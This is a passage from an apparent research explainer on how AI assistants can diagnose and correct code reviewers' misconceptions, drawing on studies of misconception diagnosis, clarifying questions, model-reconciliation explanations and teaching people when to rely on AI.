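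The wording of the request matters. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. If an assistant asks a reviewer how the patch works, the reviewer may reply that it stops orders from failing, which is what the patch is for. The assistant would do better to ask what happens, step by step, from when the shop sends the request to when a charge appears on the customer's card.

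### Predicting what the output will do

A prediction question describes a case and asks what the output will do in it. The lost-reply question is one example, especially if the assistant asks how many times the customer pays. The right answer is twice, but a reviewer with the false belief about timeouts may say once. This question is harder to evade than a request for an explanation, because it requires a number and a vague answer is easy to spot. A simulation can also determine the right answer, so nobody has to rely on the assistant for it.

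The main drawback is that someone has to think of the case. Anyone who thinks of a lost reply could test the patch for it, and that would be enough to reject this patch. Asking the reviewer as well is still useful because the same belief will affect how they judge other changes, including ones that nobody thinks to test.

Prediction questions can also give away the answer. A reviewer who had never considered lost replies may understand the danger as soon as they read the question. That is good for the patch, but the assistant may wrongly conclude that the reviewer knew all along. The assistant could find out what reviewers believed beforehand by starting with a question that reveals less, such as what the customer's bank statement might show after a timeout.

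A reviewer can answer a question correctly and still misjudge the risk. They can trace the code, see that it sends a second request if a reply is lost, and answer "twice", while remaining convinced that replies never get lost in practice. They would then approve the patch. Asking how often they expect replies to get lost would reveal this belief.

### Answering comprehension questions

Comprehension questions test whether someone has understood the output itself. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, used them in an experiment with 20 computer science students. Each student read six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long, and could use Google's Gemini chatbot for three of them. After each piece, students answered four multiple-choice questions, one each on how to modify the code, its purpose, its structure, and what it would do when run. White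 and colleagues call the last kind "mental execution", and it resembles a prediction question. Students could still see the code during the quiz but could not use Gemini, and they had only two to three minutes, which left little time to reread the code.

Throughout the reading and the quiz, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. People respond more slowly when another task takes up more of their attention, so the delay measures mental effort. Students reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had AI help, but their own ratings of effort and difficulty did not differ significantly. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when Gemini was no longer available.

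White and colleagues think students who used Gemini probably understood the code less well and so had to work harder to answer questions about it. They acknowledge that extra effort can also signal closer engagement. The scores don't settle which explanation is right, because they averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI help and 3.23 without it. Students got full marks on about half of the quizzes, so the questions were too easy to show much of a difference. About a quarter of the students said they had let Gemini's explanations replace reading the code. One of them felt they had "missed a lot of vital information" as a result.

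This was a small study of students reading short programs, and professional reviewers may behave differently. But the students didn't notice that they were working harder, which is another reason not to rely on what reviewers report about themselves.

White and colleagues deliberately wrote code that required no knowledge of a particular subject. This made the comparison fairer, but their quiz could not have detected a false belief about how payments work. Most comprehension tests would have the same limitation. A reviewer of the payment patch could correctly answer how many times it retries, whether the amount changes, and what happens after the last attempt, then approve it because of a false belief about payments that none of these questions tested.

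Comprehension questions are quick to answer and easy to mark, but someone has to write them and know the right answers. An assistant could do this for each new patch. If it shares the reviewer's misunderstanding, though, it will mark a wrong answer as correct. Reviewers can also pass by guessing or by looking up each answer in the code without understanding how the parts fit together.

### Giving reasons for the verdict

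Asking why a reviewer approved a patch takes little extra effort, since many reviewers already write comments. The answer may show an assistant the reviewer's whole misconception, as in "No charge went through, so it's safe to resend." Asking for reasons also separates reviewers who reach the same verdict for different reasons, as the second part of a two-tier test does.

But people can leave out the belief that mattered. A reviewer of the payment patch might write "The code is clear and the tests pass", which is true, and not mention timeouts because what a timeout means seems too obvious to state. A reviewer may also decide from a general impression and look for reasons only when asked.

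The encyclopedia article *Illusion of explanatory depth* notes that asking people for reasons may also strengthen their beliefs, because they think selectively of supporting points, whereas asking for an explanation may make them confront what they don't know. The article gives no figures, so the claim is only grounds for caution. Still, it seems sensible to ask for explanations and predictions before the verdict, when the reviewer has no decision to defend, and to ask for reasons afterwards.

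### Choosing the most informative question

Reviewers have time for only a few questions, so an assistant has to choose which ones to ask. It could pick the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer will reduce the assistant's uncertainty most on average. AISI raises this idea for questions that people ask a model, but it applies equally to questions that an assistant asks people.

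Researchers measure uncertainty in bits. If *p* is the probability that the reviewer understands the patch, the uncertainty is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when the two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when the assistant is certain. Suppose that a reviewer is equally likely to understand the patch or not. One who understands it answers the lost-reply question correctly with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule then gives the assistant's new estimate after each answer:

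| Answer | Probability of this answer | Probability that the reviewer understands | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.68 bits |
| Wrong | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.50 bits |

The average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.60 bits. The assistant started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question reduces it by about 0.40 bits. Even after a correct answer, there is almost a one in five chance that the reviewer misunderstands the patch, so a second question may be worthwhile.

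Now suppose the assistant asks, "Do you understand the retry logic?" If everyone says yes, the probability stays at 0.5 and the question provides no information. The same is true of any question that both kinds of reviewer are equally likely to answer correctly, such as how many times the patch retries.

The assistant also learns less from a question when it already expects the reviewer to understand the patch. If nine reviewers in ten understand it, the lost-reply question yields only about 0.16 bits. It therefore makes sense to save such questions for changes that people often misunderstand.

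An open answer can give the assistant more information than a choice between two options. Suppose three kinds of reviewer are equally likely: one who understands the patch, one who thinks a timeout means no charge, and one who has mistaken the order number for an identifier. If they can only answer "once" or "twice", the last two will both say "once", and the answer yields 0.92 bits, assuming nobody answers by mistake. If they also explain their answer, the assistant can tell all three apart and gains 1.58 bits. Explaining takes longer, so the assistant has to weigh the extra information against the reviewer's time.

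Information gain also doesn't measure whether a belief matters. An assistant may be very unsure whether a reviewer knows how many seconds the server waits for a reply, so asking could yield a lot of information. But the answer has no bearing on whether the patch is safe, so the assistant should count only the beliefs that could affect the verdict.

The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 are made up for the example. A company could estimate real ones by asking many reviewers the same question and separately checking which of them understood the problem. This would be practical only for questions it reuses often. For a new patch, the assistant would have to judge which false beliefs are plausible and how a reviewer who held each one would answer.

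## How well language models can tell what a person misunderstands

Unlike the subtraction programs, a language model can read what a person wrote and describe a false belief that is not on a predefined list. How well this works depends heavily on the task and the age of the model.

### From a wrong answer to a misconception

A language model can diagnose a misconception by picking an entry from a full catalogue of misconceptions. Alternatively, a search can find the entries that resemble the person's answer, and the model can rank them. The model can also describe the misconception in its own words, without using the catalogue.

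Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, combined these methods. They used 922 conversations between pupils and tutors on an online maths platform, in which the tutors had identified 546 different misconceptions. In one conversation, a pupil had answered 14 to 7². The system handles such a case in three steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model reads the question, the pupil's answer and the conversation, then writes a short guess at the misconception.
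2. **Retrieve.** A smaller model converts the guess and every label in the catalogue into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The system keeps the labels closest to the guess.
3. **Rerank.** A language model compares the guess with each label on this shortlist and puts the best match at the top.

The tutor labelled this pupil's error "Confuses squaring and multiplying by 2 or doubling". The system chose "Multiplies base by exponent instead of raising to power". Both labels explain the answer of 14, and they may describe the same belief. But a pupil who thinks the small 2 means "double" might not know what to do with 7³, while one who multiplies by the exponent would answer 21.

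Reranking is necessary because embeddings can match labels that share only a topic. For example, when a pupil thought a line's gradient was where it crosses the y-axis, the system suggested that the pupil had confused gradient with horizontal change. Reranking with Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the right label to the top in 73 of 229 cases. When Mitton and colleagues instead gave that model all 546 labels at once, it was worse at picking the right one than a simple keyword search.

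Better models may not need extra steps to identify misconceptions. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested small models on 220 maths errors with 55 possible misconceptions. Adding generation, retrieval and reranking steps raised the weakest model's accuracy from 7.7% to 25.5%, but the strongest model did slightly better without them (54.5% against 51.8%). The model that was worst at naming misconceptions was best at noticing whether there was a mistake, so these seem to be separate abilities. Models did worst on conceptual errors, which are the kind the payment reviewer makes.

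Leading models do much better on an easier test. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) used 60 questions about what short Python programs do, two for each of 30 known misconceptions, and paired each question with a wrong answer that matched the misconception. Given a question and its wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the right misconception from the list 98.3% of the time and described it correctly in its own words 91.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.7% and 86.7%.

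These scores show how well models do when the question is well chosen and the wrong answer has a single cause. No students took part, and some of the wrong answers nearly state the misconception. For example, one program checks that a list has something in it before looking at the first item, lst[0]. Python skips the second step if the list is empty, but some beginners think it always does both. The wrong answer that matches this misconception is that the program fails with an error "from evaluating lst[0] on an empty list".

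### Predicting the next mistake

A tutor who understands a pupil's mistake should be able to predict the pupil's next one. Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MALRULELIB*, tested whether language models can do this. They wrote programs for 101 mal-rules (systematic wrong procedures) from the education literature and for 498 problem templates. Each template produces problems of one form with different numbers. A model sees one problem with a pupil's wrong answer and has to predict the same pupil's answer to another.

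For example, a pupil works out √(x² + 25) for x = 8 and answers 13, adding 8 and 5 as if the root of a sum were the sum of the roots. The pupil then has to find how far someone is from the start after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The same mistake would lead the pupil to answer 11, although the correct distance is about 8.5 blocks.

Chen and colleagues tested nine models:

| Task | All nine models | Four largest |
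|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7% | 68.8% |
| Predict the pupil's answer, same template | 56.1% | 67.2% |
| Predict the pupil's answer, new template | 40.5% | 49.8% |
| Predict it on a new template, after seeing the pupil's working | 46.5% | 55.9% |
| Apply a misconception described in words | 32.3% | 43.2% |

To predict the pupil's answer, a model has to work out the pupil's wrong rule and apply it, although its training has pushed it towards correct answers. Chen and colleagues think this conflict explains much of the gap between solving problems and predicting mistakes. Another likely cause is that several rules can produce the same wrong answer, as with the answer 35 for 71 − 46, so even an excellent tutor would sometimes guess wrong.

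Every model did worse on new templates, so some of the success on familiar ones probably came from copying the example's pattern without identifying the rule behind it. An assistant would face the same difficulty if it saw a reviewer approve the payment patch and had to predict how they would judge a patch that resends refunds.

Seeing the pupil's working helped eight of the nine models. Working matters even more in training, according to *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three small models to reproduce algebra misconceptions. The models never learned them from wrong final answers alone, however many examples they saw, but could learn them from step-by-step solutions. Even then, 5 to 80 examples of each misconception were too few. A company that wanted to train an assistant on its reviewers' mistakes would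 therefore need a large record of their reasoning as well as their verdicts.

The pupils in these tests were programs that applied one rule every time, so real pupils would be harder to predict. On the other hand, none of the nine models was among the most capable, and the lowest scores in the table may already be out of date. Yeltekin also described a misconception to each model and asked it to answer as a student who had it. Claude Opus 5 chose the expected wrong answer 96.7% of the time, though it had at most four options and did not have to work out a number. Some models specialised for programming did badly. Qwen3-coder, for example, gave the correct answer instead 53.3% of the time, and its reasoning showed it starting from the misconception and then switching to solving the problem.

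### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A person can also have a misconception and still get the answer right. Imran and Bulathwela (2026) found in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* that models often miss the misconception in such cases, and named this failure the correct answer trap (CAT). One pupil explained that (−8) − (−5) is −3 because 8 minus 5 is 3 and "there are negatives". The answer is right, but the same reasoning gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

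Imran and Bulathwela used 20,964 expert-labelled explanations that pupils had written on Eedi, a maths platform. Only 343 (1.6%) combined a right answer with flawed reasoning. Of these, 71% came from two of the 15 questions, because a common wrong method happened to give the right answer with the numbers in those questions.

Two small models that the researchers trained for this task caught fewer than 58% of the flawed explanations. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model without that training, caught 83.6% and correctly accepted 94.0% of the sound ones. Letting it reason for longer did not help. Because flawed explanations are rare, even this model would raise about four false alarms for each flawed explanation it caught. Among 1,000 pupils, about 16 would have a hidden misconception, and the model would find 13 of them but wrongly flag more than 50 others.

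Reviewers can also reach the right verdict from a false belief. Suppose another payment patch does include the protective identifier, and the reviewer approves it because they think a timeout means no charge. The verdict is right, so an assistant that checks only verdicts won't detect the false belief until the reviewer gets a patch without the identifier.

Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *The Correct Answer Trap*, later added a "needs clarification" category for explanations that are too short to judge. Gemma 4 26B, a model that schools could run on their own computers, then caught 83.6% of the flawed explanations and marked another 11.5% as unclear, but it wrongly flagged 18.0% of the sound ones. Imran and Bulathwela suggest following up with a similar problem on which the suspected misconception would give a wrong answer. They argue that false alarms do little harm if they lead only to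 another question, since explaining is good practice for pupils anyway. They have not yet tried the follow-up questions on pupils, and professional reviewers with thirty patches to review may be less willing to answer extra questions.

### Misconceptions in code

The closest match to code review comes from programming courses. *McMining* (Al-Hossami and Bunescu, 2026) gave models four to eight programs by the same student and asked what misconception, if any, the programs shared. For example, a student may believe that Python's range(n) counts from 1 to n, when it counts from 0 to n − 1. This student's factorial program will multiply by zero and return 0 for every positive number. The same error in several programs is much better evidence of a misconception than one error, which may be a typing mistake.

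Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 81.4% accuracy. It scored only 69.0% when it examined the programs one at a time, although OpenAI's o3-mini did about equally well either way. In 41 cases, Claude also found a misconception that the code exhibited but the researchers had not planted, such as treating Python's two division operators as interchangeable. This is encouraging for reviewing, because an assistant would often have to identify beliefs that nobody has listed.

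The main weakness was false alarms. Claude was right about 93.3% of the sets that contained a misconception but only 59.3% of those where all the code was correct. Al-Hossami and Bunescu point out that teachers could first run tests to remove the correct programs. This would not work for the payment patch, which passes its tests. Accuracy also fell to 42–50% on misconceptions that required a model to reason from the student's point of view, such as false beliefs about the order in which Python carries out operations.

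Claude Sonnet 4.5 created the simulated student programs by inserting misconceptions into correct code, which may have made the misconceptions easier for the same model to find. Students' programs also contain more evidence of the students' beliefs than reviewers' verdicts do of the reviewers' beliefs, because reviewers are reading someone else's code. An assistant could partly make up for this by studying a reviewer's comments on several patches together.

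### Noticing misunderstanding in conversation

Researchers in these studies told the model to look for misconceptions, but in an ordinary conversation it has to notice them without being told. People do this through grounding, which means establishing that they understand each other. They ask what the other person meant, confirm that they have understood, and correct mistakes.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed logs of people using chatbots. Users sought or offered clarification in 6% of their messages and the models in 2%. Users also asked about sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the models did. In 45% of their replies, the models wrote more than the user had asked for. Misunderstandings also persisted. In one set of logs, 12% of conversations began with a sign of trouble, such as a user correcting the model, but after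 one such message, the next had a 30% chance of showing trouble too.

The difference in clarification is weaker evidence against the chatbots than it seems, because people playing the assistant in a separate set of conversations, mostly about bookings and travel, also clarified in only 2% of their messages. The chatbots may have had more need to clarify, though, because their users made vaguer requests.

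Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 real requests, some of which called for a question. Models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini asked one in only about 2% of those cases. But when a second system predicted which requests would cause trouble and told a small model to ask a question, the small model's overall score rose to 54%, compared with an average of 23% for the models without this help. This suggests the models could ask questions but usually did not.

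Those models are now old. More recent evidence is mixed, and much of it also comes from smaller or older models. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models had to identify an object from a description and could ask for clarification. GPT-5-mini asked on 13% of items, and the models remained highly confident. *When and What to Ask* (2026) warns that accepting a user's mistaken statement may amplify the misunderstanding, but reports that training made models better at clarifying and at reaching the right answer.

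In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner could see a target pattern and had to tell the other which four of 24 pieces to place, and where. In half of the pairs, the partner giving instructions could also see the other's board, and these pairs solved more puzzles. People working together usually ask more questions when they cannot see each other's work, but the pairs whose instructor could not see the board clarified and corrected less. When one participant asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the board and went on to the next instruction. An assistant that sees a reviewer's verdict but not their reasoning is in a similar position. Poelitz and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently.

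To notice a misunderstanding, a model also has to keep what the other person knows separate from its own knowledge. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list what each character in 895 short stories believes. The best model scored 61.6% on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong beliefs. Models had particular difficulty working out which facts each character had access to. An assistant with this weakness might wrongly assume that the reviewer knows replies can get lost.

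### Feeling understood

AI assistants now ask clarifying questions more often, which can have drawbacks. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. In one case, the assistant asked whether participants wanted to install the lock themselves. The lock it recommended matched their answer but would take two weeks to arrive, although they needed it installed within one.

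| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reading each recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who answered questions felt better understood and checked less, although they did not report trusting the assistant more in general. They accepted 60% of recommendations that had a fault in something the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. Asking about installation seems to have made people feel that installation was settled.

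The questions also made the recommendations more personal, so Zheng and colleagues cannot tell whether people relaxed because the assistant asked questions or because the recommendations suited them. The questions were about what people wanted, so they had no wrong answers. A question that does have wrong answers, such as what happens when a reply gets lost, might make a reviewer think harder. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which questions designed to prompt reasoning helped people spot flawed claims. Still, a reviewer who has just discussed timeouts with an assistant may feel that the problem has been handled, so an assistant should not treat the reviewer's satisfaction as evidence that the misunderstanding is gone.

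### When the assistant may be the one who is wrong

The researchers in the diagnostic tests knew the right answer, but an assistant that disagrees with a reviewer may itself be wrong. How likely that is depends on how reliable they both are. Let *a* be the probability that the assistant is right about a yes-or-no question, and *r* the probability that the person is. If their errors are independent, the probability that the person is the one who is wrong when they disagree is:

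*a*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*]

Some made-up numbers show how much this can vary:

| | Assistant right | Person right | Person wrong, given a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil learning subtraction | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Reviewer on a routine patch | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Expert reviewer on an unusual patch | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

A tutoring system can safely treat the pupil as wrong when they disagree, but an assistant that did the same with an expert reviewer would be mistaken more than two-thirds of the time in the last case, and it might talk the reviewer out of a correct verdict. The formula also covers only disagreements, so it can't detect a misconception that the assistant and reviewer share.

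Reviewers may also know things that the assistant does not. Suppose a reviewer says that the customer will pay only once even if the reply gets lost, because the request contains an order number. The assistant may conclude that the reviewer has mistaken the order number for a protective identifier. But the reviewer may know from years of working with this payment service that it rejects a second charge for the same order, which the assistant could not learn from the patch. The assistant should therefore ask why the reviewer expects a single charge before it offers a diagnosis.

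A reliable reference makes false diagnoses less common. When Imran and Bulathwela removed the description of the expected method from Gemma's instructions, the model caught just as many flawed explanations, but it wrongly flagged 25.4% of sound ones, up from 18.0%. For the payment patch, the reference could be the payment service's documentation or a simulation. When nobody can test the work or check it against a source, the assistant can still ask for the reviewer's reasons, but it has to judge them with the same knowledge that may have misled it.

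## Choosing which false belief to correct

A reviewer may be wrong about several things, and correcting all of them would take time and might not change the verdict. Researchers in AI planning, where programs work out sequences of actions that reach a goal, have studied a similar choice since 2017. They ask what a robot needs to tell a person who disagrees with its plan.

### Two models of one task

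The Fetch robot may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, so its best plan for carrying a block is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the risk of toppling will think that tucking in the arm is unnecessary. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to introduce a method in which a robot explains its plan by correcting the person's understanding of the task.

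In planning, a model consists of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, conditions that must be true beforehand, and effects. The optimal plan reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), an explanation is necessary when the system's best plan is not the best from the person's perspective. For example, a Fetch robot could instead follow the plan that the person expects, but it might then fall over.

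Call the robot's model *R*, the person's model *H* and the plan *π*. Let cost(*π*, *M*) be the cost of the plan under a model *M*, and best(*M*) the cost of the cheapest plan under that model. The plan is optimal for the robot:

cost(*π*, *R*) = best(*R*)

An explanation is a set of changes, *X*, each of which brings the person's model into agreement with the robot's on one more point. It is complete if the plan is also optimal under the changed model:

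cost(*π*, *H* + *X*) = best(*H* + *X*)

For Fetch, one correction is enough. Once the person learns that Fetch can only move with its arm tucked, they can see that the shorter plan would fail. They still don't know everything the robot does, but they no longer have a reason to object.

This explanation is fragile, however. Suppose the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. They don't know that tucking in the arm lowers it, so they now think the plan lacks a step. They have learned something true, and it has turned them against a good plan. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if this cannot happen. The plan must stay optimal under every larger set of changes, *Y*, that contains *X* and agrees with the robot's model:

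cost(*π*, *H* + *Y*) = best(*H* + *Y*)

The smallest monotonic explanation for Fetch has two parts: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking in the arm lowers the torso. It doesn't include the only fact in the smallest complete explanation, that moving requires a tucked arm. A system therefore can't always find the smallest monotonic explanation by adding facts to the smallest complete one.

### Searching for the right changes

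The search for the smallest complete explanation starts from the person's model. It tries single changes, then pairs, then larger sets, and stops at the first set that makes the robot's plan optimal. To save time, it first tries changes that affect the actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expects.

The search for the smallest monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and restores the person's mistakes and gaps one by one, looking for the largest set that the robot can safely leave uncorrected. The explanation consists of everything else. If restoring one mistake makes the plan look wrong, the search can skip every larger set that includes it. Ten differences between the models give 1,024 possible combinations, but with this shortcut the search examined only 32 to 128 of them in four test problems.

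Chakraborti and colleagues deleted parts of the robot's model at random to create simulated people, then compared the lengths of the explanations:

| Type of problem | Differences between the models | Smallest complete explanation | Smallest monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Directing a rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

The method shortens the explanation a lot when most differences don't affect the plan, as with the rover, but barely shortens it when nearly all of them do. It can also be slow because it has to check whether the plan is optimal after every change. Finding the smallest complete explanation for a block-stacking problem took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. Researchers have since looked for faster methods, and *On Exploiting Hitting Sets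 for Model Reconciliation* (2020) tests a logic-based one that also works on problems outside planning.

### How people used these explanations

The simulated people could always work out the best plan from the facts they had. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) describes a mock rescue set up to test whether real people could use such explanations. A robot is inside a damaged building, and its human commander is outside with an old map that doesn't show which paths have become blocked or clear.

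In one study, 22 participants played the robot and each explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. When they only had to convince the commander that a route was possible and the best available, most marked every difference between the two maps. When they also had to use as little information as possible, most marked only the smallest sufficient set. This suggests that people can identify the facts that matter, but may not limit themselves to those facts unless asked to be brief. Many also added written notes, some of which compared the route with a specific alternative the commander might have expected.

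In another study, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether each route was the best or merely possible. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and gave up 5 for an explanation. Participants who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

This is encouraging, but Chakraborti and colleagues did not compare these participants with people who judged the same routes without explanations. Participants also knew from the start that their map might be out of date, so they had little reason to resist a correction. A reviewer with a misconception has no such warning. Every route participants saw was possible, although they were told they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible one. The study therefore can't show whether these explanations help people reject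 a plan that would fail, which is at least as important in oversight.

Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to caution and the effort of checking a route. A person can have all the relevant facts and still not see what follows from them, so a correction may need to state the conclusion as well as the facts.

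### A payment patch and three facts

Reviewers can also reject good work. Suppose the AI model writes a new payment patch that is safe, and its reviewer knows that the service may have charged the card even if no reply arrives. The reviewer rejects the patch because they think that resending the request could charge the customer twice. They are unaware of three facts:

- Fact K: each request carries an identifier, so the payment service ignores repeats. (A software library adds it automatically, so it doesn't appear in the patch.)
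- Fact E: the payment service forgets identifiers after 24 hours.
- Fact F: the patch stops retrying after 12 hours.

The reviewer assumes that the service would remember an identifier for ever and that the patch keeps retrying until it gets a reply. Their verdict depends on which of the facts they learn:

| Facts the reviewer learns | Could the customer pay twice, in the reviewer's view? | Verdict |
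|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, after any retry | Reject |
| E, F, or both | Yes, after any retry, because the request seems to have no identifier | Reject |
| K | No | Approve |
| K and E | Yes, if a retry comes after 24 hours | Reject |
| K and F | No | Approve |
| K, E and F | No, because retries stop 12 hours before the service forgets | Approve |

The assistant's goal is now the verdict that the reviewer would reach if they knew all three facts, rather than an optimal plan. Let *V*(*S*) be the reviewer's verdict after learning a set of facts *S*, and let *D* be the full set. *S* is sufficient if *V*(*S*) = *V*(*D*). It is stable if *V*(*T*) = *V*(*D*) for every set *T* that contains *S* and lies within *D*.

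The forward search starts from what the reviewer believes and tries single facts. It finds that K is sufficient but not stable, because adding E reverses the verdict. The backward search starts with all three facts and removes one at a time. Removing K or F leads to a rejection, so the explanation must include both, while removing E leaves the approval in place. K and F together are therefore the smallest stable explanation. A reviewer who hears both will still approve the patch after reading about the 24-hour limit, while one who hears only K may withdraw the approval and wonder why the assistant didn't mention the limit.

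Telling the reviewer F as well as K takes one more sentence, and it also helps if the assistant isn't sure what the reviewer already knows. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines the robustness of an explanation as the total probability of the possible models of the person under which the explanation works. Suppose the assistant is certain that the reviewer doesn't know K or F, but thinks there is a 30% chance they know E. K alone then has a robustness of 0.7, because it fails if the reviewer knows E. K and F together have a robustness of 1.

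An explanation with a robustness of 1 may include things the person already knows, which Sreedharan and colleagues warn can annoy them and reduce trust. They suggest first asking what the person knows. In their example, a robot asks its commander, "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?" That question gives away the answer. To find out whether the reviewer knows E, the assistant could instead ask how long the payment service keeps an identifier.

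An assistant can also use the reviewer's objection to narrow the search. If the reviewer says they would accept a version that never retries, the assistant only needs to show that the patch is at least as safe as that version. Sreedharan and colleagues describe this as comparing the plan with the alternatives the person has in mind, which can require fewer facts than showing that it beats every alternative.

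Choosing a correction this way depends on predicting the reviewer's verdict for each set of facts. In planning, a program can calculate which plan is best under any model, but an assistant helping with code review would have to judge what the reviewer would decide after learning K but not E. This may be hard for language models, since even the larger ones that Chen and colleagues tested often failed to work out the answer that follows from a misconception described in words.

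Both searches also produce explanations that leave out E, the 24-hour limit, which may matter most in the long run. A reviewer who knows only K and F understands why this patch is safe, but would probably approve another that keeps retrying for three days. To prevent that mistake, the assistant should mention the limit even though it doesn't affect today's verdict. The assistant has to consider how a correction would affect many cases to choose well.

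### Finding the cases where people trust an AI wrongly

In work published from 2021 to 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues developed a method that considers many cases to correct people's beliefs about when an AI system is reliable. A person might trust an AI too much on one type of case and too little on another, but can learn only a few lessons about this, so the method looks for the lessons that would prevent the most errors.

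*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) used examples to teach people when to rely on an AI. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could let a simulated AI answer instead. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. An algorithm chose nine practice questions, and after each one participants wrote down what they had learned about the AI. Only 25 of the 50 participants drew the right lessons, such as which topics the AI was good at. They scored 62.8 out of 100 on a measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Some of this gap may be because more able participants were also better at spotting the pattern.

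Two years later, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had a language model put the lessons into words. Their algorithm looks for a region, meaning a group of similar cases in which people would do better with a different rule about when to rely on the AI. The gain from teaching the rule for a region *N* is:

*G*(*N*) = sum over the cases in *N* of (loss with the person's current habit − loss with the new rule)

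If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the gain is the net number of errors the rule prevents. Suppose a reviewer trusts the author model and so approves 40 of its patches that resend requests, and 12 of these patches are faulty. If the reviewer would make 7 mistakes by judging the patches themselves, a rule against relying on the model has a gain of 5. If they would make 15, the gain is −3, and they should keep trusting the model even though it is often wrong.

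The method has four steps:

1. **Record what people do.** Some participants do the task without the AI and then with it. This shows how accurate they are alone and when they choose to rely on it.
2. **Find a region.** The algorithm converts the cases into embeddings and searches for a centre and a radius that give a large gain. A region must be neither too small nor too large, and most of its cases should call for the same action (using the AI's answer or ignoring it). The algorithm then looks for the next region, taking the first rule into account.
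3. **Describe it.** A language model reads 15 cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, then writes a short description. The algorithm finds an outside case that fits the description well and an inside case that fits it badly, and the model revises the description to account for them. In one example, a description of highways at night gained the detail that they were uncongested.
4. **Teach it.** The person tries a case from the region and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the recommended action, more examples, and how accurate people and the AI are in that region. At the end, they repeat any cases they got wrong.

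Mozannar and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some also saw recommendations about whether to use the AI's answer while they worked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
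|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after teaching | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, after teaching and with recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Person with AI, with recommendations only | 81.4 | 69.8 |

Teaching helped people find traffic lights, and this was the only statistically significant improvement over working with the AI without teaching. A simpler form of teaching, which used regions from another algorithm and left out the descriptions, reached 80.4%. The experiment doesn't show whether the difference between the two forms of teaching came from the better regions, the descriptions or chance.

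Teaching made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people had less to gain because the AI was much more accurate than they were, and because GPT-3.5's explanations often included expressions of uncertainty. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, where the AI will often be more capable than its reviewers. Recommendations without teaching seemed to make people perform worse, although that result could be due to chance.

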